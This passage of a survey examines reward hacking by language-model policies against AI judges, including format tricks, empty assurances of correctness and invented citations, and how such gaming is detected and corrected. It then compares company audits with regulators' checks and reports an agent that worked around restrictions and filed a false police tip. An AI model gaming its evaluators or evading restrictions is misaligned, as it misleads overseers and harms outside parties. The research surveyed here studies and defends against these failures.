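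Nobody has tested the gap as a training reward, and it would probably fail. A policy could close the gap by learning to ignore the rubric, since its answers would then be equally probable with or without it. Mahmoud and colleagues checked that the rubric-guided answers had not deteriorated in their runs, but those runs did not reward the policy for ignoring the rubric.

### Stress tests

Turning an answer's bullet points into paragraphs should not change its quality much. If the answer's score drops sharply, the judge was probably rewarding the bullet points. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) automates this check.

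The test makes five versions of an answer with a different format and five with reworded or condensed content. If F is the average drop in score from changing the format and C is the average drop from changing the content, it calculates

$$G = \frac{F}{F + C}$$

and flags the answer when G is above about 0.6. In one example, a clear summary lost 0.08 from the format changes and 0.15 from the content changes, so G was 0.35. A repetitive summary full of headers and bullet points lost 0.31 from the format changes and actually gained from the content changes. The judge had given the two summaries almost the same score, but people rated them 7.9 and 5.1 out of 10.

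Human annotators labeled 1,200 cases and found that about 17% exploited the judge. Akter and colleagues combined the stress test with two other detectors and report a *precision* of 74.2% (the share of flagged cases that the annotators also considered exploitation) and a *recall* of 78.6% (the share of all exploitation that the system caught). At those rates, the system would catch about 161 of 205 real cases and wrongly flag another 56.

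These headline figures are probably a little high. They match the best result among the eight task-judge combinations, and another table in the paper gives 71.7% and 75.2% for the full system.

The stress test also often misses exploits that do not depend on format. On its own, it caught only 12% of flattering agreement, 14% of confident false claims and 18% of invented citations. A second detector, which checks for a falling correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings, caught 67% to 71% of these cases. It needs human ratings, which the researchers had collected at ten checkpoints.

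Akter and colleagues also used the warnings to adjust training. When the system detected exploitation, it cut the scores of the offending answers by 20%, switched judges at random or removed data. People preferred the trained model's answers 60.4% of the time with these corrections and 52.1% without them, and the corrections added about 2% more computation. This is good evidence that the warnings can be useful in training. Over a longer run, though, penalizing only format tricks could lead a policy to invent citations, which the stress test rarely catches.

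### Planting a bias to test the detectors

A detector is hard to test on an ordinary training run because nobody knows exactly when the exploitation began. Wang, Hao and colleagues built a testbed called CHERRL, in which they plant a flaw in the scoring themselves. One judge scores each answer against a rubric, and a second judge adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contains a chosen feature: particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise or a special format. They can then compare the score with and without the bonus at every step.

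They trained a policy with 4 billion parameters on instruction-following and medical tasks, with one planted bias per run. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. In the other two, it probably produced the rewarded feature too rarely for training to reinforce it. Exploitation generally began earlier when the feature was already more common in good answers, perhaps because ordinary training then led the policy to produce it more often.

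The researchers also built an AI agent that looks for exploitation in the training log. It sees the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the bonus. It compares early and late answers to form a hypothesis about what changed, then narrows down when the change began. The best version's estimate of when the change began was off by an average of 20 steps across the six runs, compared with 33 to 70 steps for general-purpose coding agents. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the problem in three of the six runs, because a single answer containing a blessing does not look suspicious.

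All six runs contained exploitation, so they can't show how often the agent raises false alarms. Each run also had only one planted bias, while a real judge may have many. The agent did not influence training, so the experiment does not show whether a policy would learn to evade the agent.

### An accidental case

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an unplanned case. Su trained four models with each of four combinations of rewards. In one of the 16 runs, a model with 4 billion parameters learned to answer questions from the HotpotQA dataset, with GPT-4o comparing its answers to the correct ones. Around step 400, its accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of questions it had not trained on, began to jump from about 5% to 95%, as graded by GPT-4o.

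Su first checked whether the responses contained the correct answer. On a fixed set of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, the results were:

| Model | Marked correct by GPT-4o | Contained the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.3% | 8.0% |
| Trained only on HotpotQA | 31.3% | 6.7% |
| Trained on a mix of tasks | 4.7% | 10.0% |

The post doesn't explain why GPT-4o marked only 31.3% correct here, compared with about 95% in the training charts. Either way, the model had not improved at answering the questions.

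To rule out random error, Su had GPT-4o grade the same responses five times. The average barely changed, and at least 95% of the individual grades were the same each time, so GPT-4o's mistakes were consistent.

The trained model's responses were longer and had more headers, bullet points and invented "Key context" sections. Su therefore asked GPT-4o to add structure to other models' responses without changing the answers. Those responses' scores rose by 7 to 13 points, which suggests that the format itself was persuading the judge. After the same treatment, the trained model's score fell by 4 points on HotpotQA but rose by 10 on SimpleQA, so its original style was not ideal for every set of questions.

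Su replaced the long grading prompt with five lines asking whether the two answers meant the same thing, and has not seen the problem since. The problem had appeared in only one of 16 runs, so its absence is weak evidence that the new prompt is safe. Su also still uses the same judge for training and evaluation. With the old judge, this meant that the held-out test showed a huge improvement instead of exposing the problem, because the model had trained against the judge even though the SimpleQA questions were new to it.

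### Stopping early

When a warning appears, the simplest correction is to go back to an earlier checkpoint. This limits the damage but does not fix the flaw in the judge. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a model on grade-school math by asking an AI judge whether each answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed, as the model filled its solutions with empty assurances that the answer was right. Stopping earlier avoided the collapse, but the judge would still have accepted those assurances in the next run.

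Stopping can also mean giving up further improvement. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier methods of continuous training improved a policy and then made it much worse. Returning to an earlier checkpoint or lowering the learning rate helped, but neither worked as well as adding a small positive constant to every reward signal, which prevented the decline.

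### Fresh labels on the current answers

Developers can periodically pause training, collect comparisons of the policy's current answers, and use them to train a new reward model, so that its training data includes the kind of answers the policy now writes.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF on a small policy with 410 million parameters. In each round, a gold judge with 7 billion parameters labeled answers to 1,000 instructions. In the first round, the gold judge's score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high divergence when the researchers restarted the policy each round.

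Pooling the labels from every round worked best. But a reward model trained only on the newest labels also avoided the collapse, using no more data than the first round's model. Fresh labels therefore help even when the amount of data stays the same.

The gains shrank after about three rounds, and a small gap between the reward model and the gold judge remained after four. Gao and colleagues' formula for repeated retraining also predicts diminishing returns, with the second round adding more than twice as much as the fourth.

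Restarting from the original policy was the safest choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy instead, it often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the last two rounds. Restarting means repeating the policy training, and pooling labels increases the compute needed to train each new reward model.

Asghari and colleagues avoid these restarts by updating both models after every 64 comparisons. With a 9-billion-parameter policy, fewer than 20,000 comparisons gave the same performance as 200,000 collected before training. Part of this reduction comes from choosing comparisons that are likely to be informative. They extrapolate to a thousandfold reduction at a million comparisons.

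This study used a larger reward model, trained on real human feedback, to simulate the raters and to grade the final policies. The study shows how efficiently a policy can learn that model's preferences. If those preferences differ from the final judge's, new labels from the same model will not correct the difference.

### Updating without new labels

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that updates the reward model without collecting more labels. R2M gives the reward model access to the policy's internal activity. After each training step, it trains a small part of the reward model to further separate the answers that the reward model scored highest from those it scored lowest.

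This raised the reward model's accuracy on a standard test set from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another. On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares answers, the trained policies' win rates were 5 to 8 points higher than those of policies trained the same way with a fixed reward model. The updates took little extra computation because most of the reward model stayed unchanged.

The results are encouraging, but the method uses no new information about what people want. If the reward model gives its highest score to a deceptive answer, the update treats that answer as the better one. Huang and colleagues tested the updated reward model's accuracy on existing comparisons, not on new human judgments of the trained policy's answers.

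### How long a trained judge lasts

A judge can become outdated even if no model trains against it. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges to pick the correct answer from pairs written by older, weaker models, then tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. Most of the models in the two groups came out less than a year apart. On difficult math problems with known answers, the judges' accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 points in all nine combinations of judge and training method.

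Judges trained on newer answers usually did worse on older ones, so the problem probably came partly from a mismatch between the answers judges were trained on and the ones they graded, and not only from newer answers being harder to grade.

Retraining from scratch on newer answers improved accuracy by 0.3 to 7.6 points. For one training method, DPO, the researchers also tried continuing to train the old judge:

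| Judge | Change in accuracy on newer answers | Gain from continued training | Gain from retraining from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | −5.5 points | 3.7 points | 7.0 points |
| Ministral, 8 billion | −1.6 points | 4.3 points | 4.3 points |
| Mistral, 24 billion | −3.2 points | 3.7 points | 4.4 points |

Continued training recovered much of the benefit and made the judges more consistent across old and new answers. New questions were often a bigger problem than new models. Accuracy was up to 10.2 points lower on questions the judge had not seen in training than on new answers to questions it had seen.

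Developers cannot use the study to predict how long other judges will stay accurate. Singh and colleagues compared two groups of models, none of which had trained against the judges being tested. A policy that trains against a judge could make it outdated within a single run, as the falling accuracy in other experiments shows.

### Adding more judges

Developers sometimes average several judges' scores, hoping the average will be harder for a policy to exploit. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that if the judges' errors average out to zero, the result of training approaches the best achievable one at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$, where n is the number of judges. Halving the remaining shortfall therefore takes about four times as many judges. Adding judges does not remove a bias they all share.

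Such shared biases have appeared in experiments. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), which used human preference data, reports that groups of reward models reduced reward hacking, but several real examples of it still occurred. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the verdicts of four judge models from different families. This made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the policy found empty arguments that most of the judges accepted.

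In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, averaging the reward models from successive rounds was no better than using the newest one when each model had 70 million parameters. Averaging helped more at 160 million parameters, but policy training then had to wait for several models to score every answer.

Showing the judge a few correct answers helped the math model more than adding judges did. When Rentschler and Roberts gave the judge the correct answer for 10% of the training problems, accuracy remained stable. With only 1%, accuracy declined slightly but did not collapse. They suggest that these problems anchored the judge's idea of correctness, so empty assurances no longer earned a consistent reward. This is a promising use of scarce final verdicts, but a judge can easily recognize the one right answer to an arithmetic problem. The same small share may not be enough for medical advice or creative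 writing.

### Keeping some verdicts unused

Every correction needs a final check, but using that check to choose a checkpoint can bias the result. Suppose a developer saves 20 checkpoints, each with a true pass rate of 65%, and the final judge reviews 200 answers from each. If the sampling errors are independent, the highest measured pass rate will average about 71%. The extra 6 points are luck, so a new sample from that checkpoint would average 65%.

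Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, explain the wider problem of reusing a held-out test. The test gives a fair estimate when the model does not depend on its results. Once people use those results to adjust a setting or decide when to stop training, the model depends on them and the estimate may no longer be fair. Standard corrections for multiple tests do not solve this if each result influences what people try next.

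One remedy is to reveal as little as possible about the held-out data. In one version, a program compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two scores are close, it reports only that they agree. Otherwise, it reports the held-out score with random noise added. This allows a very large number of checks, but each disagreement leaks some information about the held-out data, so the number of disagreements has to be limited. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) instead recommends using one set of data to explore and another to confirm the findings.

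Yes-or-no answers also limit how much information leaks. Ten of them can form at most 1,024 different sequences. If a test used once would mislead a developer only one time in a million, then by Dwork and colleagues' argument, the risk after ten such answers is at most about one in a thousand.

These methods protect against luck in the choice of test cases but not against flaws in the judge. If a held-out AI judge gives high scores to confident false claims, choosing the checkpoint it scores highest favors a policy that makes them.

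A developer therefore needs separate sets of final verdicts for correcting the reward, choosing a checkpoint and checking the chosen model. Asghari and colleagues split their prompts this way, with 200,000 for training, 1,000 for choosing settings and checkpoints, and 1,000 for the final evaluation, although the same simulated rater judged all three sets.

If the final judge is a person, the developer can't collect the last set of verdicts in advance, because the answers to be judged don't exist until the model is finished. But the developer can reserve unused prompts and enough of the reviewers' time. If the model fails this check and the developer changes the training in response, the next version needs new prompts and new verdicts.

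## Company audits in place of a regulator's

A developer can choose which maintainers or doctors make a final check and reserve their time, but it can't schedule a regulator. Regulators decide which products to investigate and may not reach one until years after its release. By then the rules may have changed, or a court may have interpreted a vague rule in a way the developer didn't expect. In the meantime, the developer uses an audit in place of the regulator's verdict.

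The company under audit often picks or pays the auditor, or employs the people who do the audit. An auditor who hopes for another contract next year may gain by passing a bad product, an incentive that a reward model doesn't have when it scores answers.

### Honest errors and reasons to pass

Better instruments and training reduce honest errors, but they do little about an auditor who would prefer not to find a problem.

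Suppose 100 companies each need an audit of one product, and 40 of the products break the rules. Nine of the ten available auditors never make a mistake, and the tenth passes everything. On randomly chosen products, the ten auditors are right 96% of the time on average. If a regulator assigns each auditor ten companies at random, the lenient one will wrongly pass about four products. If the companies choose, all 40 with products that break the rules can go to the lenient auditor. Every product then passes, and 40% of the verdicts are wrong even though the auditors' skills haven't changed.

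A company can also exploit honest auditors by hiring several and publishing only the best result. If each auditor has an independent 10% chance of missing a violation, five audits give the company a 41% chance of getting at least one pass. This resembles best-of-n selection, except that the company chooses among several verdicts on one product rather than among several products.

Errors that mostly favor the company suggest an incentive but don't prove one, since AI judges with nothing to gain can be lenient too. A study in India provides stronger evidence because it compared the same auditors under different incentives.

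### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly audits for highly polluting plants. The plants hired and paid the auditors, who reported to the state's pollution regulator. The written rules looked strict because the regulator could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports and no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row.

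Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the regulator, that tested different incentives for auditors at 473 plants. For two years, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in a randomly chosen half of the sample and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later. In the second year, pay also depended on how well an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per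 audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. For particulates, a form of air pollution, the auditors had placed 73% of these plants just inside the legal limit, at 75% to 100% of the permitted level. The repeat readings placed only 19% there and found 59% of the plants over the limit, compared with 7% in the auditors' reports.

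Across all the pollutants, the approximate shares of readings within the limits were:

| Rules | Auditors' readings | Back-checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new rules removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Many audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at plants under the new rules, so a better selection of auditors can't explain the result. The higher fee may have helped, though, by covering the cost of real measurements.

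The new rules also led plants to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at these plants than at the others. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. They expect the changes to depend on one another. An auditor facing only back-checks could still win business through a reputation for leniency, and a plant could still offer a side payment for a good report if higher pay were the only change.

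The lesson about incentives probably applies to AI audits, but the effect may differ in size. The auditors in Gujarat compared physical measurements with numerical limits, and a back-checker could repeat a reading with similar equipment. An AI auditor may have to decide whether a company's human oversight is "effective," which no instrument measures. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test, so a back-checker who repeats the test could get the same wrong result.

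Truthful reports also mattered in Gujarat because the regulator acted on violations. In the year before the study, about one plant in ten had lost its water or electricity supply as a penalty. More accurate AI audits would have less effect if companies expected nobody to act on the findings.

### Banks that estimated their own risk

Sometimes a company has no outside auditor and measures itself with a method the regulator has approved. Large banks began doing this under Basel II, an international agreement introduced in 2007. A bank's own models estimated the chance that each borrower would default within a year. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank had to hold against losses on that loan.

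Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied how this worked in Germany. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, 45 adopted the new system, moving their loans to it in stages as supervisors approved the models. A firm could therefore borrow from two banks that both estimated its chance of default, while only one bank's estimate affected that bank's capital requirement. For the same firm in the same year, estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they determined capital requirements.

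The averages for all the loans at these 45 banks, from 2008 to 2012, show how the estimates compared with what happened:

| | Estimate determined capital | Estimate did not |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual yearly default rate | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks charged more interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests they understood the real risk. If they had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%.

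Banks understated risk most where they had most to gain. The understatement was larger for firms with a low estimated risk, where a small reduction in the estimate saves the most capital, and for banks with less capital to spare. A recession early in the period can't explain why two banks gave different estimates for the same firm in the same year, although it could have made any model too optimistic.

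Risk estimates for existing loans did not change significantly when the loans moved to the new system, so banks don't seem to have simply lowered them. The errors were larger for loans issued after the reform. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law and say that their paper is not about outright fraud. One possible explanation is that a bank lends more to borrowers whose risk its model underestimates, much as a policy learns to write answers that its judge overrates.

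The approved models were better than the unapproved ones at telling borrowers who would default from those who wouldn't. Here again, a model can rank borrowers well while its estimates are too low overall, so a supervisor could have confirmed that riskier borrowers received higher estimates and still approved models that left banks with too little capital.

The closest parallel in AI is a company whose own safety tests determine which safeguards it must use. The German evidence gives reason to doubt that a regulator can remove the incentive problem by approving the test method in advance. But the final check in this study was the default rate, which can be measured every year because banks make so many loans. Serious AI failures are rarer and more varied, so a similar bias in safety tests could take much longer to detect.

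### Language models as compliance assessors

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, to assess whether the systems comply before selling them. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that an assessment can take two and a half days and cost €7,500 per system, and tests whether language models could do part of the work.

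GPT-4.1-mini wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional systems, many with deliberate violations. Each excerpt covered one of five articles of the Act, on subjects such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Three members of a six-person team of qualified lawyers, law graduates and law students rated how likely each excerpt was to comply, on a scale from 1 to 5. Ten language models then rated the same excerpts.

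The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' median rating on all but seven excerpts. Other models were too lenient. OpenAI's o3-mini rated 54.2% of the excerpts above the experts' median and only 1.7% below it. Telling GPT-4o to be harsh reduced its leniency but made its ratings worse on the study's other three measures.

The experts agreed only moderately, scoring 0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Two of them leaned strongly in opposite directions, and leaving them out raised the score to 0.786. One excerpt about a credit-scoring system received ratings of 1, 5 and 5. If a scheme like Gujarat's paid auditors to match a back-check on such a case, the payment would depend partly on which expert did the back-check.

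The legal experts rated the excerpts before any court had interpreted the Act and before the technical standards that will spell out its requirements were finished. A model that matches these experts therefore predicts their opinions well, but those opinions may or may not predict an official ruling. The fictional companies had nothing to hide, but Marino and colleagues warn that a real developer could write its documentation to please an AI assessor.

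*Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) found that smaller models were less reliable. Four models with up to 7 billion parameters matched the reference verdicts on 49 compliance cases only 51.5% to 69.1% of the time. Changing the order of the questions lowered agreement by up to 25 points.

Many small companies will instead turn to online compliance checkers, most of which are questionnaires. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of these tools. Ten covered the EU AI Act's bans and its rules for deciding whether a system is high-risk, but only four or five covered each of the detailed duties that follow, such as risk management, data governance and cybersecurity. A company could easily learn that its system is high-risk without learning whether it complies.

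None of the 12 tools checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent. One chatbot wrongly classified a system as prohibited, then changed its verdict to high-risk when the user objected. The objection helped here, but a company could also object to a correct verdict. It could also leave out facts or reword its description until the result improved. Tao and colleagues identified this danger but did not measure how often it occurs. They also did not establish definitive legal answers, so their study is better evidence of what the tools omit than of how often their verdicts are wrong.

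Specialist tools aren't necessarily more accurate than general ones. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) describes how the company regenold tested AI assistants on 110 questions about the Act. Only two of the five specialist assistants beat all three general-purpose systems overall, and the overall score also rewarded speed, brevity and precise references. In the easier version of the test, those two and GPT-5.5 with a simple document search each gave fully correct answers to about 90% of the questions. GPT-5.4 graded the answers, and a human reviewer agreed with all 50 verdicts they checked.

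A standard can also change during an assessment, as happened in this contest. The answer key reflected the law as of May 1, 2026, but amendments took effect on July 27, while regenold was still testing contestants. An assistant that applied the new law to a question about deadlines could have lost marks.

### What EU regulators can enforce

Those amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems. This timetable combines dates from CMS (2026), a law firm, with those in AKOS's *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from a Slovenian public agency, and other legal summaries:

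| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The original bans, and a duty to promote AI literacy |
| August 2, 2025 | Rules for providers of general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Most other duties that the Omnibus did not postpone, including transparency rules |
| December 2, 2026 | New bans on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material |
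| December 2, 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in areas that the Act lists, such as hiring |
| 2028 | Duties for the remaining high-risk systems |

Providers whose generative AI systems were on the market before August 2026 also had until December 2, 2026 to start marking their output in a machine-readable way. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine for breaking the new bans at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the maximum for failing to mark output at €15 million or 3%.

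The Act's original timetable also let the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models from August 2, 2026, a year after their duties began. The Omnibus expanded the enforcement role of the Commission's AI Office, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

In December 2026, regulators can act against a banned image generator or unmarked AI output. But they can't yet penalize the provider of a hiring system for failing the requirements on risk management, data or human oversight. AIReg-Bench covers these requirements, and companies will have to assess themselves against them before any regulator has ruled on a real case.

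### What the US government can see

The United States relies on a voluntary arrangement. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *Lawfare*, a publication on law and national security, argued in October that the result works like a licensing system. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

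Early access lets government testers run their own tests instead of relying on a company's results. It does not by itself show them what a model did during training or when the company used it internally. Thirty days is also short for finding a problem that appears only after long use.

In early November, *The Information* reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Without the government's findings, the public can't tell whether government testers reached the same conclusions as the companies.

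### Company reviews and a late discovery

AI companies also review their own models. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI described its use of *safety cases*, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. A safety case makes the company's reasoning easier to examine, but the company gathering the evidence is the one that wants to release the model.

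Outsiders can check this work in a few ways, all of them limited. Government testers may get a model before release, but they don't publish what they find. Independent testers such as Gray Swan can choose their own scenarios, but they can't find an incident in a company's internal records by testing a finished model. Critics can examine published safety reports, as cheema did with Anthropic's figures on test awareness, but they depend on the company to publish the relevant numbers.

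An episode at Anthropic shows why access to internal records matters. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, the company reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

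In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. According to news reports, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable."

A government test before release would probably not have caught this, because Haiku 4.5 had been on the market since 2025. The police could see the tip but had little chance of tracing it to an AI evaluation. Anthropic was best placed to discover what had happened, and still took about two months to do so.

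The case is also evidence that companies don't always hide bad news, since Anthropic investigated and published an embarrassing result. But the report can include only the incidents the company found. Outsiders can't calculate what share of all such incidents these represent without independently searching a sample of the same records.

### The missing comparison

No published study has compared AI companies' audits with regulators' verdicts on the same systems. Studies of AI compliance tools have relied on legal experts or the text of the law instead, and the pollution and banking studies don't involve AI.

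A regulator could begin to fill this gap by rechecking a random sample of company assessments soon after they arrive, before the product or the rules change much. It could also let some companies choose their auditors and assign auditors to others at random, which would help separate honest errors from the effect of incentives. This would be more practical for hiring or credit-scoring software, which many companies sell, than for the most advanced models, which come from only a few developers.

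Even a small sample could expose a problem as common as the one in Gujarat. If 29% of company assessments were falsely favorable, 20 random rechecks would find about six of them on average, with about a one in a thousand chance of finding none. A sample that small could easily miss rarer violations.
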